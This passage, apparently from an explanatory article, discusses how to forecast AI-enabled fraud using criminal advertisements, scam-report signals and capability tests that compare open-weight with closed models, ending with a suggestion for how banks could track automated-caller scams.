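Criminal use is most helpful for forecasting criminal harm, where official loss figures are slow to appear. The FBI's figures for 2025 came out in 2026, so a new kind of fraud that began in January 2025 could have run for more than a year before it appeared in them. An advertisement or a seized tool could reveal it much sooner.

Dupont suggests combining the advertisements with several faster signals, including real-time scam reports, the number of fraudulent messages and calls that defenders intercept, and the rate at which new accounts appear on platforms that scammers use. He would investigate any kind of fraud that grew quickly and seemed highly coordinated, to see whether AI was responsible. Sometimes the cause will be ordinary software, as it was for the 49 million accounts in the case Europol described.

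Capability tests can give earlier warning. AISI compared open-weight models, which criminals can run without a supplier watching, with the best closed models. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, an attack that the best closed model can first carry out in January should be possible with an open-weight model between May and August, which would give defenders four to seven months to prepare.

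That forecast gives the earliest date at which criminals could use the method on their own machines. Whether they adopt it depends on whether it earns more than what they already do, and evidence of criminal use is more useful than the tests for judging that. Dupont expects AI to become profitable in scams before it does in malware, partly because organisations have AI systems defending them and most individuals don't. He calls this assessment very uncertain. A bank could start checking it now by recording each month how many customers report conversations with automated callers and how much money those customers lose.
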